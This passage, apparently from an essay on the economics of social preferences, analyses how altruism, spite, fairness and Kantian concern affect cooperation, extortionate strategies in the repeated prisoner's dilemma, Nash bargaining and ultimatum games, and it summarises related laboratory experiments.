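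The altruists with α = 0.5 could still cooperate under a different rule, which Alger and Weibull don't consider because they restrict themselves to grim trigger. Suppose that after a defection the culprit must cooperate forever while the victim defects. The victim is willing to do this, since it gets 10 per round. The culprit gets 5, which is better than the 3 it would get by defecting as well, so it complies. A player who defects would then gain 1 unit of utility at once and lose 4 in every later round, which deters any player with a δ of at least 1/5. Selfish players using grim trigger need a δ of at least 1/2. So altruists may be able to punish a culprit by taking from it even when they are unwilling to punish it by mutual defection. The players do have to agree about who the culprit is, which is hard when each thinks the other defected first.

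Altruists may also have trouble enforcing agreements because, as Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. In their model, which Alger and Weibull restate, each of two people owns a good and decides how much of it to keep. Each needs some of both goods, and the best arrangement is for each to keep half. If the arrangement breaks down, two selfish people keep as much as they can (99% in the numerical example) and get about 45% of the payoff from cooperating. Two altruists with α = 1/9 keep only 90% and get about 77%.

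A breakdown is less painful for these mild altruists, so the threat of one deters them less. They are also less tempted to cheat, but this effect is smaller. By Alger and Weibull's formula, the δ they need rises from about 0.25 to about 0.33, an increase of a third (the paper gives 40%). Further altruism raises it more, although perfect altruists need no patience at all, since they gain nothing by cheating. Altruism had the opposite effect in the donation game because players there can only cooperate or defect, so after a breakdown mild altruists give each other nothing, just as selfish players do.

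*The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (Povey, 2012) separates three effects that these examples combine. Altruists are less tempted to harm others (the temptation effect) and less willing to inflict punishment (the willingness effect). Some punishments, such as a fine whose proceeds go to other people, also hurt them less (the severity effect). Someone with α = 0.9 who pays a fine of 10 feels a loss of only 1, because she values the 10 that others receive at 9.

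In Povey's model of repeated play, the efficient equilibrium breaks down when altruism is high but just short of perfect. Perfect altruists aren't tempted to defect. People who are slightly less altruistic are still a little tempted, but they are hardly willing to punish anyone who defects, much like a parent who can't bring herself to punish a child even mildly. Altruism can therefore make cooperation easier or harder to sustain, with no general rule about which.

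Altruism can also reward bad behaviour even when nobody has broken an agreement. Alger and Weibull cite a model by Lindbeck and Weibull in which people save too little for old age because they expect those who care about them to help. Everyone in the model would be better off if they could all commit to refusing help.

### Altruism and free riders

In a group, a member who stops cooperating punishes everyone, including those who did their share. Groups therefore often single out free riders, for example by criticising or shunning them. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, model a group whose members contribute effort e, between 0 and 1, to a shared project. After seeing what everyone contributed, each member can pay to harm others. How much a member cares about another depends on what the other contributed:

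weight = a + λ(2e − 1)

Here a is unconditional altruism, and λ is the strength of reciprocity, the tendency to like people who contribute and dislike those who don't. Someone who contributes 1/2 gets a weight of exactly a. People who contribute less get a lower weight, and if it falls below zero the others are willing to pay to hurt them. Setting the weight to zero gives the smallest contribution that escapes punishment:

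e = (λ − a)/(2λ)

With λ = 0.6, this is 0.5 when a = 0 and 0.25 when a = 0.3. More altruistic groups tolerate more free riding.

If fear of punishment sustains contributions, they will fall along with this threshold. Suppose a group has ten members, each unit of effort raises every member's payoff by 0.2, and effort e lowers the contributor's own payoff by e²/2. Selfish members who did not fear punishment would contribute 0.2. With λ = 0.6 and a = 0, everybody contributes 0.5 to avoid punishment, and each member gains 0.875. With a = 0.3, everybody contributes 0.25 and gains only 0.47. Nobody punishes anyone in either case, so the more altruistic group does not make up any of this loss by punishing less.

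Once a passes 0.36, members contribute more than they need to avoid punishment, and further altruism raises contributions. But even as a approaches 1, contributions reach only about 0.37 in this example, less than in the group with no unconditional altruism. One reason is that Hwang and Bowles apply the weights to the average payoff of the other members, so in a group of ten, an a of 0.3 equals an α of only 1/30 towards each other member. Altruists who put a large weight on every other member would contribute a lot without any threat of punishment.

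The model assumes that people punish because they want to hurt free riders, and several experiments that Hwang and Bowles cite support this. In one experiment, the game was played only once, so punishment could not improve later behaviour, and punishing cost the punisher as much as the target, so it could not narrow the gap between them. Even so, 60% of cooperators punished defectors. In another experiment, people punished even though the targets would not learn of it until the game was over.

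Some evidence also suggests that altruists punish less. Among American students, each additional standard deviation of altruism was associated with 0.13 standard deviations less spending on punishment. Russian adults who contributed more punished low contributors less, after the researchers controlled for others' contributions and many personal characteristics. These correlations are modest and don't show that altruism lowers contributions in real groups.

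Other kinds of concern could reverse the result. Someone who cares about the people a free rider has let down might become angrier with the free rider, and Hwang and Bowles accept that this could offset the reluctance to punish. They also note that inequity aversion can strengthen the motive to punish, since free riders tend to earn more than contributors. In the model, more altruism cannot reduce contributions if members reward high contributors instead of punishing low ones.

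### How an extortionate strategy works

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the ratio between its own surplus and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. A player's surplus is its payoff minus the payoff from mutual defection, which is zero in the donation game. An extortionate strategy with a ratio of χ = 3 guarantees that the extorter's surplus is three times the target's.

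Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a particularly simple version for the donation game. The extorter always defects after the target has defected. After the target has cooperated, the extorter cooperates with probability

p = (b + χc)/(c + χb)

With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, p is 0.6. Suppose the target cooperates in a fraction f of all rounds. The extorter then cooperates in 0.6f of them, and their average material payoffs per round are

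extorter: 3f − 0.6f = 2.4f

target: 3 × 0.6f − f = 0.8f

If the target always cooperates, the extorter gets 2.4 and the target 0.8. If the target never cooperates, both get nothing. The target can't get a better ratio by choosing its moments cleverly, as a short proof by Hilbe and colleagues shows. It follows how the extorter's readiness to cooperate changes from one round to the next:

| Extorter's move, target's move | Payoffs: extorter, target | Extorter's payoff minus 3 × target's | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
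|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | −4 | 0.6 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1, 3 | −10 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3, −1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a round in which the extorter cooperated counts as 1 and a round in which it defected counts as 0, then in every row the extorter's chance of cooperating next differs from this number by a tenth of the figure in the third column. After mutual cooperation, for example, it goes from 1 to 0.6, a change of −0.4. A probability can't keep rising or falling forever, so these changes must average zero over a long game. The third column must therefore average zero too, which means that the extorter's average payoff is three times the target's. Press and Dyson proved the result with determinants of matrices, and the wider family of strategies that fix a linear relation between the two payoffs is called "zero-determinant".

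Whether this counts as extortion in the ordinary sense depends on which outcome it is compared with. The extorter only threatens to defect, as a selfish player in a one-shot game would do anyway, and a target who complies gets more than it would from mutual defection. In this respect the strategy is closer to very hard bargaining than to kidnapping. Compared with mutual cooperation, though, the target loses 1.2 and the extorter gains 0.4. Neither player gets the other 0.8, because the extorter passes up 40% of its chances to give the target 3 units by giving up 1.

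### Which targets comply

A selfish target cooperates if it is patient enough. Each time it cooperates, it gives up 1 unit now for a 60% chance of receiving 3 units in the next round. That chance is worth 1.8δ now, so the target cooperates if δ is at least 0.56. Press and Dyson pointed out that always cooperating is the best reply to an extortionate strategy for a player who wants the highest average payoff.

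An altruistic target has even more reason to comply. With α = 0.5, its utility from always cooperating is 0.8 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2 per round, and because its α is above 1/3, it would cooperate even if the extorter never did. A Kantian also complies, because always cooperating gives it the most it can get against the extorter (0.8) and the most it could get if both players acted alike (2). A spiteful target with α below −1/3 would rather both players got nothing than earn 0.8 while the extorter earns 2.4, so an altruistic target that becomes spiteful enough may start refusing to cooperate.

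Inequity aversion can protect a target without any general ill will. If the target's surplus is s, the extorter's is χs, so the target is behind by (χ − 1)s and its utility is

s − φ(χ − 1)s

This is negative when φ is greater than 1/(χ − 1). For χ = 3, a target refuses once φ is above 0.5. An extorter who knows φ and wants the target to comply can therefore set χ no higher than 1 + 1/φ, which changes what each player earns:

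| Target's φ | Highest χ it accepts | Extorter's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Up to 2.67 | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.11 | 1.68 |

Caring about fairness to oneself protects a target from extortion, but sympathy for the extorter does not. A target who hates being behind ends up with more money than a selfish one, provided that the extorter knows this and adjusts its demand. If the extorter sticks to χ = 3 regardless, a target with φ = 1 refuses and gets nothing, while a selfish target would have earned 0.8. Refusing does at least hurt the extorter more than the target, since the extorter loses three units for every unit the target gives up.

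### Unbending strategies

A target can also protect itself with a fixed strategy that makes greater extortion unprofitable. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) reports earlier work on these "unbending" strategies. Against a player who never abandons one, an extorter does best by lowering χ towards 1, the value at which the split is fair.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. Such a strategy guarantees that either both players get the payoff from mutual cooperation or the generous player falls further short of it than the opponent does. One example, for a donation game in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 to give the other player b = 3, always cooperates after the opponent has cooperated and cooperates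 40% of the time after the opponent has defected. If the opponent always defects, the generous player gets −0.4 and the opponent 1.2. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 2, so the generous player's shortfall of 2.4 is three times the opponent's 0.8.

Now suppose an extorter meets a target who uses this generous rule and will not change it:

| χ | Extorter's payoff from a fully compliant target | Extorter's payoff from the generous target | Generous target's payoff |
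|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The extorter gains by demanding more from a target who always complies. With the generous target, however, a higher χ means that the extorter defects more often, the target responds by cooperating less, and the extorter's payoff falls. Always defecting would give the extorter even less, 1.2. Any target who always cooperates after cooperation, and forgives defection less than two thirds of the time, gives the extorter this incentive to demand less.

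Standing firm leaves the target worse off if the extorter is equally stubborn. Against an extorter who will never move from χ = 3, the generous target gets 0.5 and could get 0.8 by giving in. Each side wants the other to adapt. Hilbe and colleagues found the same advantage in adapting less when they modeled two species that evolve at different speeds, such as a host and the microbes living inside it. The hosts evolved more slowly and came to use extortionate strategies, while the microbes adapted by cooperating. With the parameters of the example, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average. The extorters also had to resist switching to constant defection, which would earn them even more against a partner who always cooperates.

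Extortion is much less successful within a single population, where extorters also meet each other and neither gets any surplus. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, extortionate strategies did well only in populations of about ten or fewer, where a player can succeed by doing better than its rivals even if everyone does badly. In larger populations, extorters mainly helped to break up groups of constant defectors, after which more cooperative strategies took over. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies replaced extortionate ones in all but the smallest populations.

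### Learning to cooperate with a selfish player

Real players rarely know the best reply to an opponent's strategy and have to find it by trial and error. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of learners in the repeated donation game. Each learner starts with a random strategy that depends only on the last round, and repeatedly considers small changes to it. A selfish learner adopts any change that raises its own payoff. With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection.

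McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the two learners with one that has different aims. It mostly adopts changes that raise the players' combined payoff when their payoffs are nearly equal, and changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart. Most pairs with one such learner ended up cooperating, even though the other learner was still selfish.

The process works even if both players begin by always defecting. Their payoffs are then equal, so the learner with broader aims tries to raise the total and starts to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. If the selfish learner takes advantage, the payoffs diverge, and the learner with broader aims gives more weight to narrowing the gap. It therefore tends to end up cooperating only if the other does, which makes cooperation profitable for the selfish learner too.

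Neither the total payoff nor fairness works as a learner's only aim. A learner that cared only about the total tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, as a strong altruist does in the one-shot game. A learner that cared only about fairness ended with equal but low payoffs, and one that combined fairness with its own payoff did about as badly as a selfish learner.

Learners with broader aims also need time to gain an advantage. When McAvoy and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learners always did better. After about 60 steps, the broader learners earned more whichever kind they met. In stag hunts, even two broader learners can get stuck in an equal but inefficient outcome, because neither can raise the total by changing alone. In some other games, including some snowdrift games, selfish learners already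 achieve the highest total, and the broader learner only makes the split more equal. These results are all for pairs, where each player has far more influence over the other than it would in a large group.

### Extortion in the laboratory

People often refuse to comply with extortionate strategies when they think they are facing another person. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had participants play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them their opponent was a program. Some programs were extortionate and others were generous, but participants would have earned most against either kind by cooperating in every round.

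The two strategies with χ = 3 from the donation game show how an extorter and a generous player can create the same incentive to cooperate. The extorter cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. The generous player always cooperates after cooperation and does so 40% of the time after defection. Cooperating with either raises the chance that they will cooperate next by 60 percentage points, so a selfish learner should learn to cooperate with both at the same rate.

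McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed the data for the most extortionate and the most generous program. Participants cooperated with both about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% of the time with the extortionate one. The difference was smaller with milder versions of the programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but less than the generous programs earned, because so many participants withheld cooperation.

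McAvoy and colleagues take this as evidence that fairness shapes how people learn. The pattern is what one would expect from people with a high φ. But a selfish participant who believed the opponent was human might also have refused, hoping to teach it to be less greedy. The choices in this experiment alone cannot separate these two explanations.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Xu and colleagues told participants that they were playing against a computer and had them play 500 rounds. Participants eventually cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

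Participants who know that the opponent is a program have neither reason to refuse, because no person gains at their expense and there is no one to teach. The longer game also gave participants more time to discover that they earned more by cooperating. Because the two experiments differ in both respects, comparing them doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

Extortion also did better among human players when a target's refusal to cooperate was less of a threat to the extorter. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated social dilemma in groups. In the main treatment, one randomly chosen member could replace one of the others after every ten rounds. Almost half of the people with this power became extorters, and they earned substantially more than those with the same power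 who didn't extort. In an isolated pair with χ = 3, the extorter loses three units for each unit the target gives up by refusing to cooperate. If the extorter can find a new partner, a target who refuses may lose its place while the extorter loses very little.

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), Becks and Milinski paid a bonus to whichever player finished ahead. Partners tried to discipline extorters by cooperating less, which lowered both players' payoffs, but the extorters did not give in when the bonus was available. Partial refusal works poorly against a player who wants to finish ahead. With χ = 3, a target who cooperates half the time cuts the extorter's average payoff from 2.4 to 1.2, but the target's own payoff falls to 0.4, so the extorter is still ahead and gets the bonus.

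## Bargaining over a division

Each player in a prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, but two people dividing a sum of money can choose among countless deals. Most of these deals are better for both people than no deal, but their interests conflict over which one to choose. A bargainer who cares about the other person tends to get less than half. Caring about a third party can lead to a share of more or less than half, depending on whether a deal or a failure to agree would hurt that party.

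### Nash's solution

In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule for the deal that two rational bargainers should reach. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains, where a player's gain is their utility from the deal minus their utility at the disagreement point. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. First, no other deal is better for both players. Second, players in identical positions gain equally. Third, removing deals that the players would not have chosen doesn't change the deal they reach. Fourth, rescaling a player's utility, as when one counts in cents instead of dollars, doesn't change it either.

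Suppose an agent and a counterpart have one unit of money to divide, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The counterpart is selfish and risk-neutral, so it values a 50% chance of the whole unit as much as half a unit for certain. If the agent is also selfish and risk-neutral, and x is its share, the product of their gains is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5. There, moving a penny from one player to the other raises one player's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Concern for others changes these percentages, so they are equal at a different share.

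### How the share depends on who is included

If the agent puts a weight of α on the counterpart, its utility from a deal is x + α(1 − x), and the product becomes

[x + α(1 − x)]·(1 − x)

The derivative of this with respect to x is 1 − 2α − 2(1 − α)x, which is zero when

x = (1 − 2α)/(2(1 − α))

With α = 0.2, the agent's share falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and at α = 0.5 or more it gets nothing. A spiteful agent with α = −0.2 gets 0.583. By its own values, the altruist does no worse than a selfish agent, because its utility is 0.5 at every α up to 0.5. At α = 0.2, for example, its utility is 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5, though an even split would have given it 0.6. Nash's rule counts the agent's pleasure in the counterpart's money as part of its gain from the deal, so the agent gets a smaller share. If the counterpart has the same α towards the agent, the two effects cancel and they split the money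 evenly.

Now suppose the agent doesn't care about the counterpart but does care about a village that the deal would pollute, and that it counts the harm as a loss of 0.2 to itself. The product is

(x − 0.2)·(1 − x)

which is largest at x = 0.6. In general, a harm of h raises the share to (1 + h)/2, and if h is greater than 1 there is no deal. The agent has more money than a selfish one would, but its utility is only 0.4. The counterpart also ends up with 0.4, so it bears half the cost of a harm it doesn't care about. The villagers suffer as much as before unless the agent passes some of the extra money on to them. Loyalty to a group can strengthen a bargainer in the same way if a bad deal would hurt the group.

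The opposite happens if a breakdown would hurt the third party. A hospital manager negotiating with the only supplier of a drug knows that patients will suffer if the talks fail. If she counts their loss as 0.2, her utility at the disagreement point is −0.2 and the product is

(x + 0.2)·(1 − x)

which is largest at x = 0.4. The product would be the same if a breakdown left the patients as they were and a deal made them better off by 0.2. Only the difference between the two outcomes matters. If the third party would lose 0.2 either way, the agent gets half, as if it did not care.

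### Bargaining for a cause

A person who spends money on herself usually gets less from each additional unit. Suppose her utility from a share x is √x. The product of the two utilities, √x·(1 − x), is largest when 1 − x = 2x, so she gets 1/3. An extra 1% of money raises her utility by 0.5%, so her percentage gain from a small transfer equals the counterpart's percentage loss when she has half as much money as the counterpart.

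If she instead wants the money for a large cause, such as vaccinating children in a country where millions have had no vaccine, the last unit may do as much good as the first. Her utility is then w·x, the product is w·x(1 − x), and her share rises to 1/2. The weight w has no effect on the result, because Nash's rule does not depend on the scale of a player's utility. So a fanatic gets no more than a mild supporter, provided both would spend the whole sum on the cause. She gets more than a selfish bargainer because the value she places on each extra unit does not fall as quickly.

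For this advantage, the value of the cause doesn't need to be linear over its whole range. Suppose the value of a cause is the square root of all the money it has, and that it already has M from other donors. The product is then

(√(M + x) − √M)·(1 − x)

and the share depends on M as follows:

| Money the cause already has (M) | Agent's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.477 |
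| 10 | 0.497 |

The linear assumption is therefore good if the sum at stake is small compared with the cause's budget. A selfish person with savings of M has the same advantage, so wealth helps a bargainer as much as devotion to a cause does.

The assumption fails if the sum is large compared with the budget or if the cause can use only so much. If a village needs only one well, which costs 0.4, an agent who cares only about the well gets 0.4. If instead saving a forest costs 0.7 and any smaller sum is useless, a deal must either give the agent at least 0.7 or leave the outcome to chance. The assumption may also fail for donors who give for the warm glow, since the tenth gift may please them less than the first, however much good it does.

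### Reasons to hide or exaggerate concern

Nash's solution assumes that each player knows the other's utility, which gives players a reason to mislead each other. An altruist with α = 0.2 who passes for selfish gets half the money and a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The hospital manager gets 0.5 instead of 0.4 if the supplier thinks she doesn't care about her patients. The agent who cares about the polluted village can raise its share from 0.6 to 0.7 by exaggerating the harm as 0.4 instead of 0.2. Counterparts therefore have good reason to doubt a bargainer who says she would happily accept less but has other people to think of. *Ultimatum Game*, an article on decision theory, mentions a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both remove the incentive to lie about one's utility and guarantee that no gains go to waste.

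### Kantian bargainers

Nash's rule specifies a deal but not how the bargainers reach it. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu analyse a game, also due to Nash, in which two players simultaneously demand shares of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, each player gets what it demanded; otherwise both get nothing. For selfish players, any two demands that add up to exactly a dollar are an equilibrium, even 99 cents and 1 cent. Another equilibrium is for both to demand the whole dollar and get nothing.

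A Kantian also considers what it would get if the other player made the same demand. For a demand of up to half a dollar, that is the demand itself. For any larger demand it is nothing, because the two demands would clash. A Kantian whose share x is more than half therefore has a utility of (1 − κ)x, and by demanding half it could have 0.5. It keeps to the larger demand only if

(1 − κ)x ≥ 0.5

The player with the smaller share, y, would cause a breakdown by demanding half. It would then get no money, but it would still have a utility of 0.5κ from making a demand that both players could have made. It accepts the smaller share only if

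y ≥ 0.5κ

With κ = 0.25, an unequal division is an equilibrium only if the larger share is at least 2/3 and the smaller at least 1/8. An even split and a 75:25 split are equilibria, but a 60:40 split is not, because an extra ten cents on the dollar is too little to make a partly Kantian player demand more than both players could get at once. Once κ is above about 0.382, only the even split is an equilibrium. Most people's κ is probably lower than that. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu cite one experimental estimate close to zero and another between 0.1 and 0.2.

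Against a selfish player, Kantian concern puts both an upper and a lower limit on what the Kantian can get. With κ = 0.6, the Kantian gets between 0.3 and 0.5. The most the selfish player can get falls as the Kantian's κ rises, but the least it can get jumps from nothing to half when κ passes 1/2. So it is unclear whether a selfish person should prefer a Kantian opponent to a selfish one.

The players may also not know each other's κ. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu consider a population with two types, where each player knows its own type and how common each type is. If players of the same type make the same demand, the more Kantian type never gets more than half in any equilibrium. The less Kantian type can get more than half, but only from the other type. Suppose half the population is selfish and the rest have κ = 0.25. In one equilibrium, selfish players demand 68 cents and Kantians demand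 32. A selfish player gets 68 cents from a Kantian and nothing from another selfish player, an average of 34 cents. A Kantian always gets 32 cents, and two Kantians leave 36 cents unclaimed when they meet. Everyone demanding half is also an equilibrium, and both types would do better in it. It is the only equilibrium if more than two thirds of the population is selfish, because selfish players then meet each other too often to gain from demanding more than half, or if the Kantians' κ is above 1/2.

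Altruism has much less effect in this game. For any α above zero, every pair of demands that adds up to a dollar is still an equilibrium. An altruist who lowers its demand does not help the other player, who still gets only what it asked for, and one who raises its demand leaves both with nothing. Altruism removes only the equilibrium in which both players demand the whole dollar and get nothing, since an altruist would rather ask for nothing and let the other have the dollar. Nash's solution, which gives the altruist 0.375, is one of many equilibria of the demand game.

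Inequity-averse players can fail to reach a deal where altruists and Kantians would reach one. If φ = 1 for both players and each demands at least two thirds of the dollar, neither gives way, because each would rather get nothing than take a third or less while the other gets the rest. The same aversion guarantees a player at least a third of the dollar in any deal it makes. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu report that between 3% and 31% of negotiations failed in free-form bargaining experiments that also recorded what participants considered fair. In several experiments, disagreement was more common when participants' views of fairness conflicted.

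### Dignity and breakdown

A bargainer may also refuse a profitable deal because of what accepting it would imply about her. *Over My Dead Body* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2009) models two partners who must decide whether to stay together and how to share what they produce. The partners could be spouses, a firm and its workers, or a majority and a minority population. Each is either strong or weak. Both know each other's type when they bargain, but they may later forget and have to infer it from the outcome.

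Suppose a strong partner would earn 6 alone and a weak one 2, and that together they produce 9. Staying together is worth 1 more than separating. If they care only about income, they can agree on any deal that gives the weak partner between 2 and 3. Now suppose each also gets pleasure from looking forward to its future income, with a weight of s, and that by then neither remembers who was strong. A weak partner who accepts a small share will know that it is weak. If it demands the strong partner's share and breaks up the partnership, it will later think that it may well have been the strong one, and will look forward to 4 on average instead of 2. The least it will accept is therefore

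(2 + 4s)/(1 + s)

The smallest share the weak partner will accept is 2 when s = 0, about 2.67 when s = 0.5 and 3 when s = 1. When s is 1 or less, pride keeps the weak partner from accepting the worst deals. The strong partner still insists on 6, so no deal is possible when s is above 1. The partners then separate and lose a total of 1, although both knew all the relevant facts when they bargained.

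Two weak partners can lose much more. Suppose they also produce 9 together, so an even split would give each 4.5. Either can end the partnership by demanding more than half, and later believe that it was the strong one and the other was to blame. When s is above 5/3, both prefer this to admitting they are equally weak, so they separate and earn 2 each.

The model depends on people forgetting inconvenient facts, and Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which they do. When two sides in a bargaining experiment received the same information, each recalled more of the evidence that favoured itself, even though the experimenters had assigned the sides. Participants in such experiments also formed conflicting beliefs about what was fair, and these differences went along with costly delays and failures to agree.

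### Inefficient deals under fairness preferences

Fairness preferences can lead players to waste money even if nobody forgets anything or is uncertain about the other player. *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency* (Rabin, 1997) compares two games in which a proposer offers either to split $20 evenly or to keep $18 and give the other player $2. In the first, an ultimatum game, a selfish proposer who expects the other player to reject the $2 will offer $10, so no money is lost.

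In the second version, she cannot reject the offer, but she can pay 10 cents to cost the proposer $3. If she retaliates this way after an unfair offer, he gets $15 and she gets $1.90. A proposer who foresees this will still make the unfair offer, because a fair one would leave him with only $10, and $3.10 will be wasted. Retaliation would deter him only if it cost him more than $8. She needs very little ill will to retaliate. Paying 10 cents to cost him $3 is worthwhile to her if her α towards him is below −1/30, while turning down $2 to cost him $18 requires an α below −1/9.

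Rabin concludes that very unequal bargaining power can itself cause waste, because a proposer who can't demand much more than half has little reason to provoke retaliation. He suggests that stronger unions might therefore mean fewer strikes. His argument is theoretical, and his claim that many people would retaliate in the second game is a prediction rather than an observation.

People who refuse unfair offers are not necessarily those with the broadest concern. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) show that, under the preferences they consider, only people with some spite reject positive offers in the ultimatum game. Kantian concern alone never leads to a rejection, but it raises the smallest offer that a spiteful person will accept. Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) cite two earlier studies in which the smallest offer people would accept was not strongly related to how generous or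 cooperative they were in other games, so a generous person may still accept a bad offer.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A responder who rejects every offer below what she considers fair will get nothing from a proposer who thinks her fair share is a cent smaller. If she accepts everything, a proposer who knows this will offer her almost nothing. *Ultimatum Game* describes a compromise suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence. The responder accepts each unfair offer with a probability just low enough to make it unprofitable for the proposer.

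Suppose they are dividing $10 and the responder considers $5 each fair. If the proposer offers x, he keeps 10 − x, so he averages less than $5 if the responder accepts with a probability slightly below

5/(10 − x)

The next table compares such a rule with the acceptance rates from an experiment that *Ultimatum Game* cites:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | People who accepted | Proposer's average against people |
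|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

A responder who follows the rule gets most of the value of a slightly unfair offer, while the proposer gains nothing by making one. People reject low offers much more often than the rule requires, but they don't always reject mildly unfair ones often enough to deter them. Among people who did well on a test of careful reasoning, 92% accepted $4 and 99% accepted $5, so a proposer would average $5.52 by offering them $4 and $4.95 by offering $5. People also accept $2 far more often if they know that the experimenter did not let the proposer offer more. They seem to react to the proposer's choice as well as to the unequal result, which is hard to explain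 by inequity aversion alone.

The rule can fail if some other responders are more lenient. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 with 70% probability, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept with 90% probability, which earns him $6.30. If more than one in 14 responders is lenient, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3. Altruists are even more lenient, since they accept any positive offer. They therefore encourage low offers to everyone else, who may have to reject such offers more often in response.

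Under the rule, honest disagreement can also make negotiations fail. If two people each believe they deserve $5.50 of the $10, the proposer offers $4.50. The responder accepts with a probability of slightly less than 4.5/5.5, or 82%, so nearly one negotiation in five fails even though neither person meant to exploit the other. If each believed she deserved $5.10, only about 4% would fail.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests an earlier version of the idea that needs no random choice: accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. If a fair deal would give each player 12 and a breakdown would give each 8, a player might accept 10 while the other gets 11, but not 11 while the other gets 13. In the comments, Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers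 its fair share. Two people who each claim $5.50 out of $10 would then get $4.50 each and waste only $1. Another commenter objected that under this scheme a player's idea of fairness affects only what the other gets, so a slightly spiteful player could reduce the other's share without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's version, such a player would also lose.

All these rules require a bargainer to turn down money they have been offered, which a selfish person would do only if the other side could foresee it. *Ultimatum Game* assumes that players can accurately predict each other's decisions. A proposer who does not know the rule, or does not believe the responder will follow it, will make unfair offers, and both sides will lose money when the responder rejects them.

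### Experiments on negotiating for others

People often bargain for a friend, a client or a colleague. If a woman bargaining for a friend values the friend's money half as much as her own, her utility from a share x for the friend is 0.5x, and by Nash's rule she gets the friend the same share that she would get bargaining for herself. Any difference must come from something else, such as how other people react to her demands.

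Two papers report that women in particular do better when they negotiate for someone else. In *Constraints and Triggers* (2005), Bowles, Babcock and McGinn found that whether people negotiated for themselves or for someone else affected women's results more than men's. In *Negotiating gender roles* (2010), Amanatullah and Morris proposed that women who negotiate for themselves expect others to dislike them for being assertive, so they hold back and get less. When they negotiate for someone else, assertiveness fits what people expect of women, and the difference between women and men shrinks.

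*Explaining gender differences in negotiation* (Mazei, Bear and colleagues, 2026), a close replication of the second paper, casts doubt on this account. About 480 participants negotiated a salary with a supposed counterpart, either for themselves or for a friend. Women asked for less than men, but negotiating for a friend did not reliably narrow the gender difference in either the salaries participants requested or the disapproval they expected.

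The targets that participants set before negotiating did show the expected pattern, but not for the expected reason. Among those who passed the attention checks, women negotiating for themselves aimed about $2,900 (half a standard deviation) lower than men did. Women and men negotiating for a friend did not differ significantly, because men aimed about $3,200 lower for a friend than for themselves, while women's targets hardly changed. Women also set a slightly lower minimum for a friend than for themselves, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Nearly half of the participants reported suspicions about the experiment, which could have weakened any effect. Still, the study does not support the idea that people bargain harder for someone they care about.

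Caring about the other side can help both parties when they have more than one issue to settle. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Carsten De Dreu, Laurie Weingart and Seungwoo Kwon found that, among negotiators who were reluctant to make concessions, those who cared about both sides' results achieved better joint outcomes than selfish ones.

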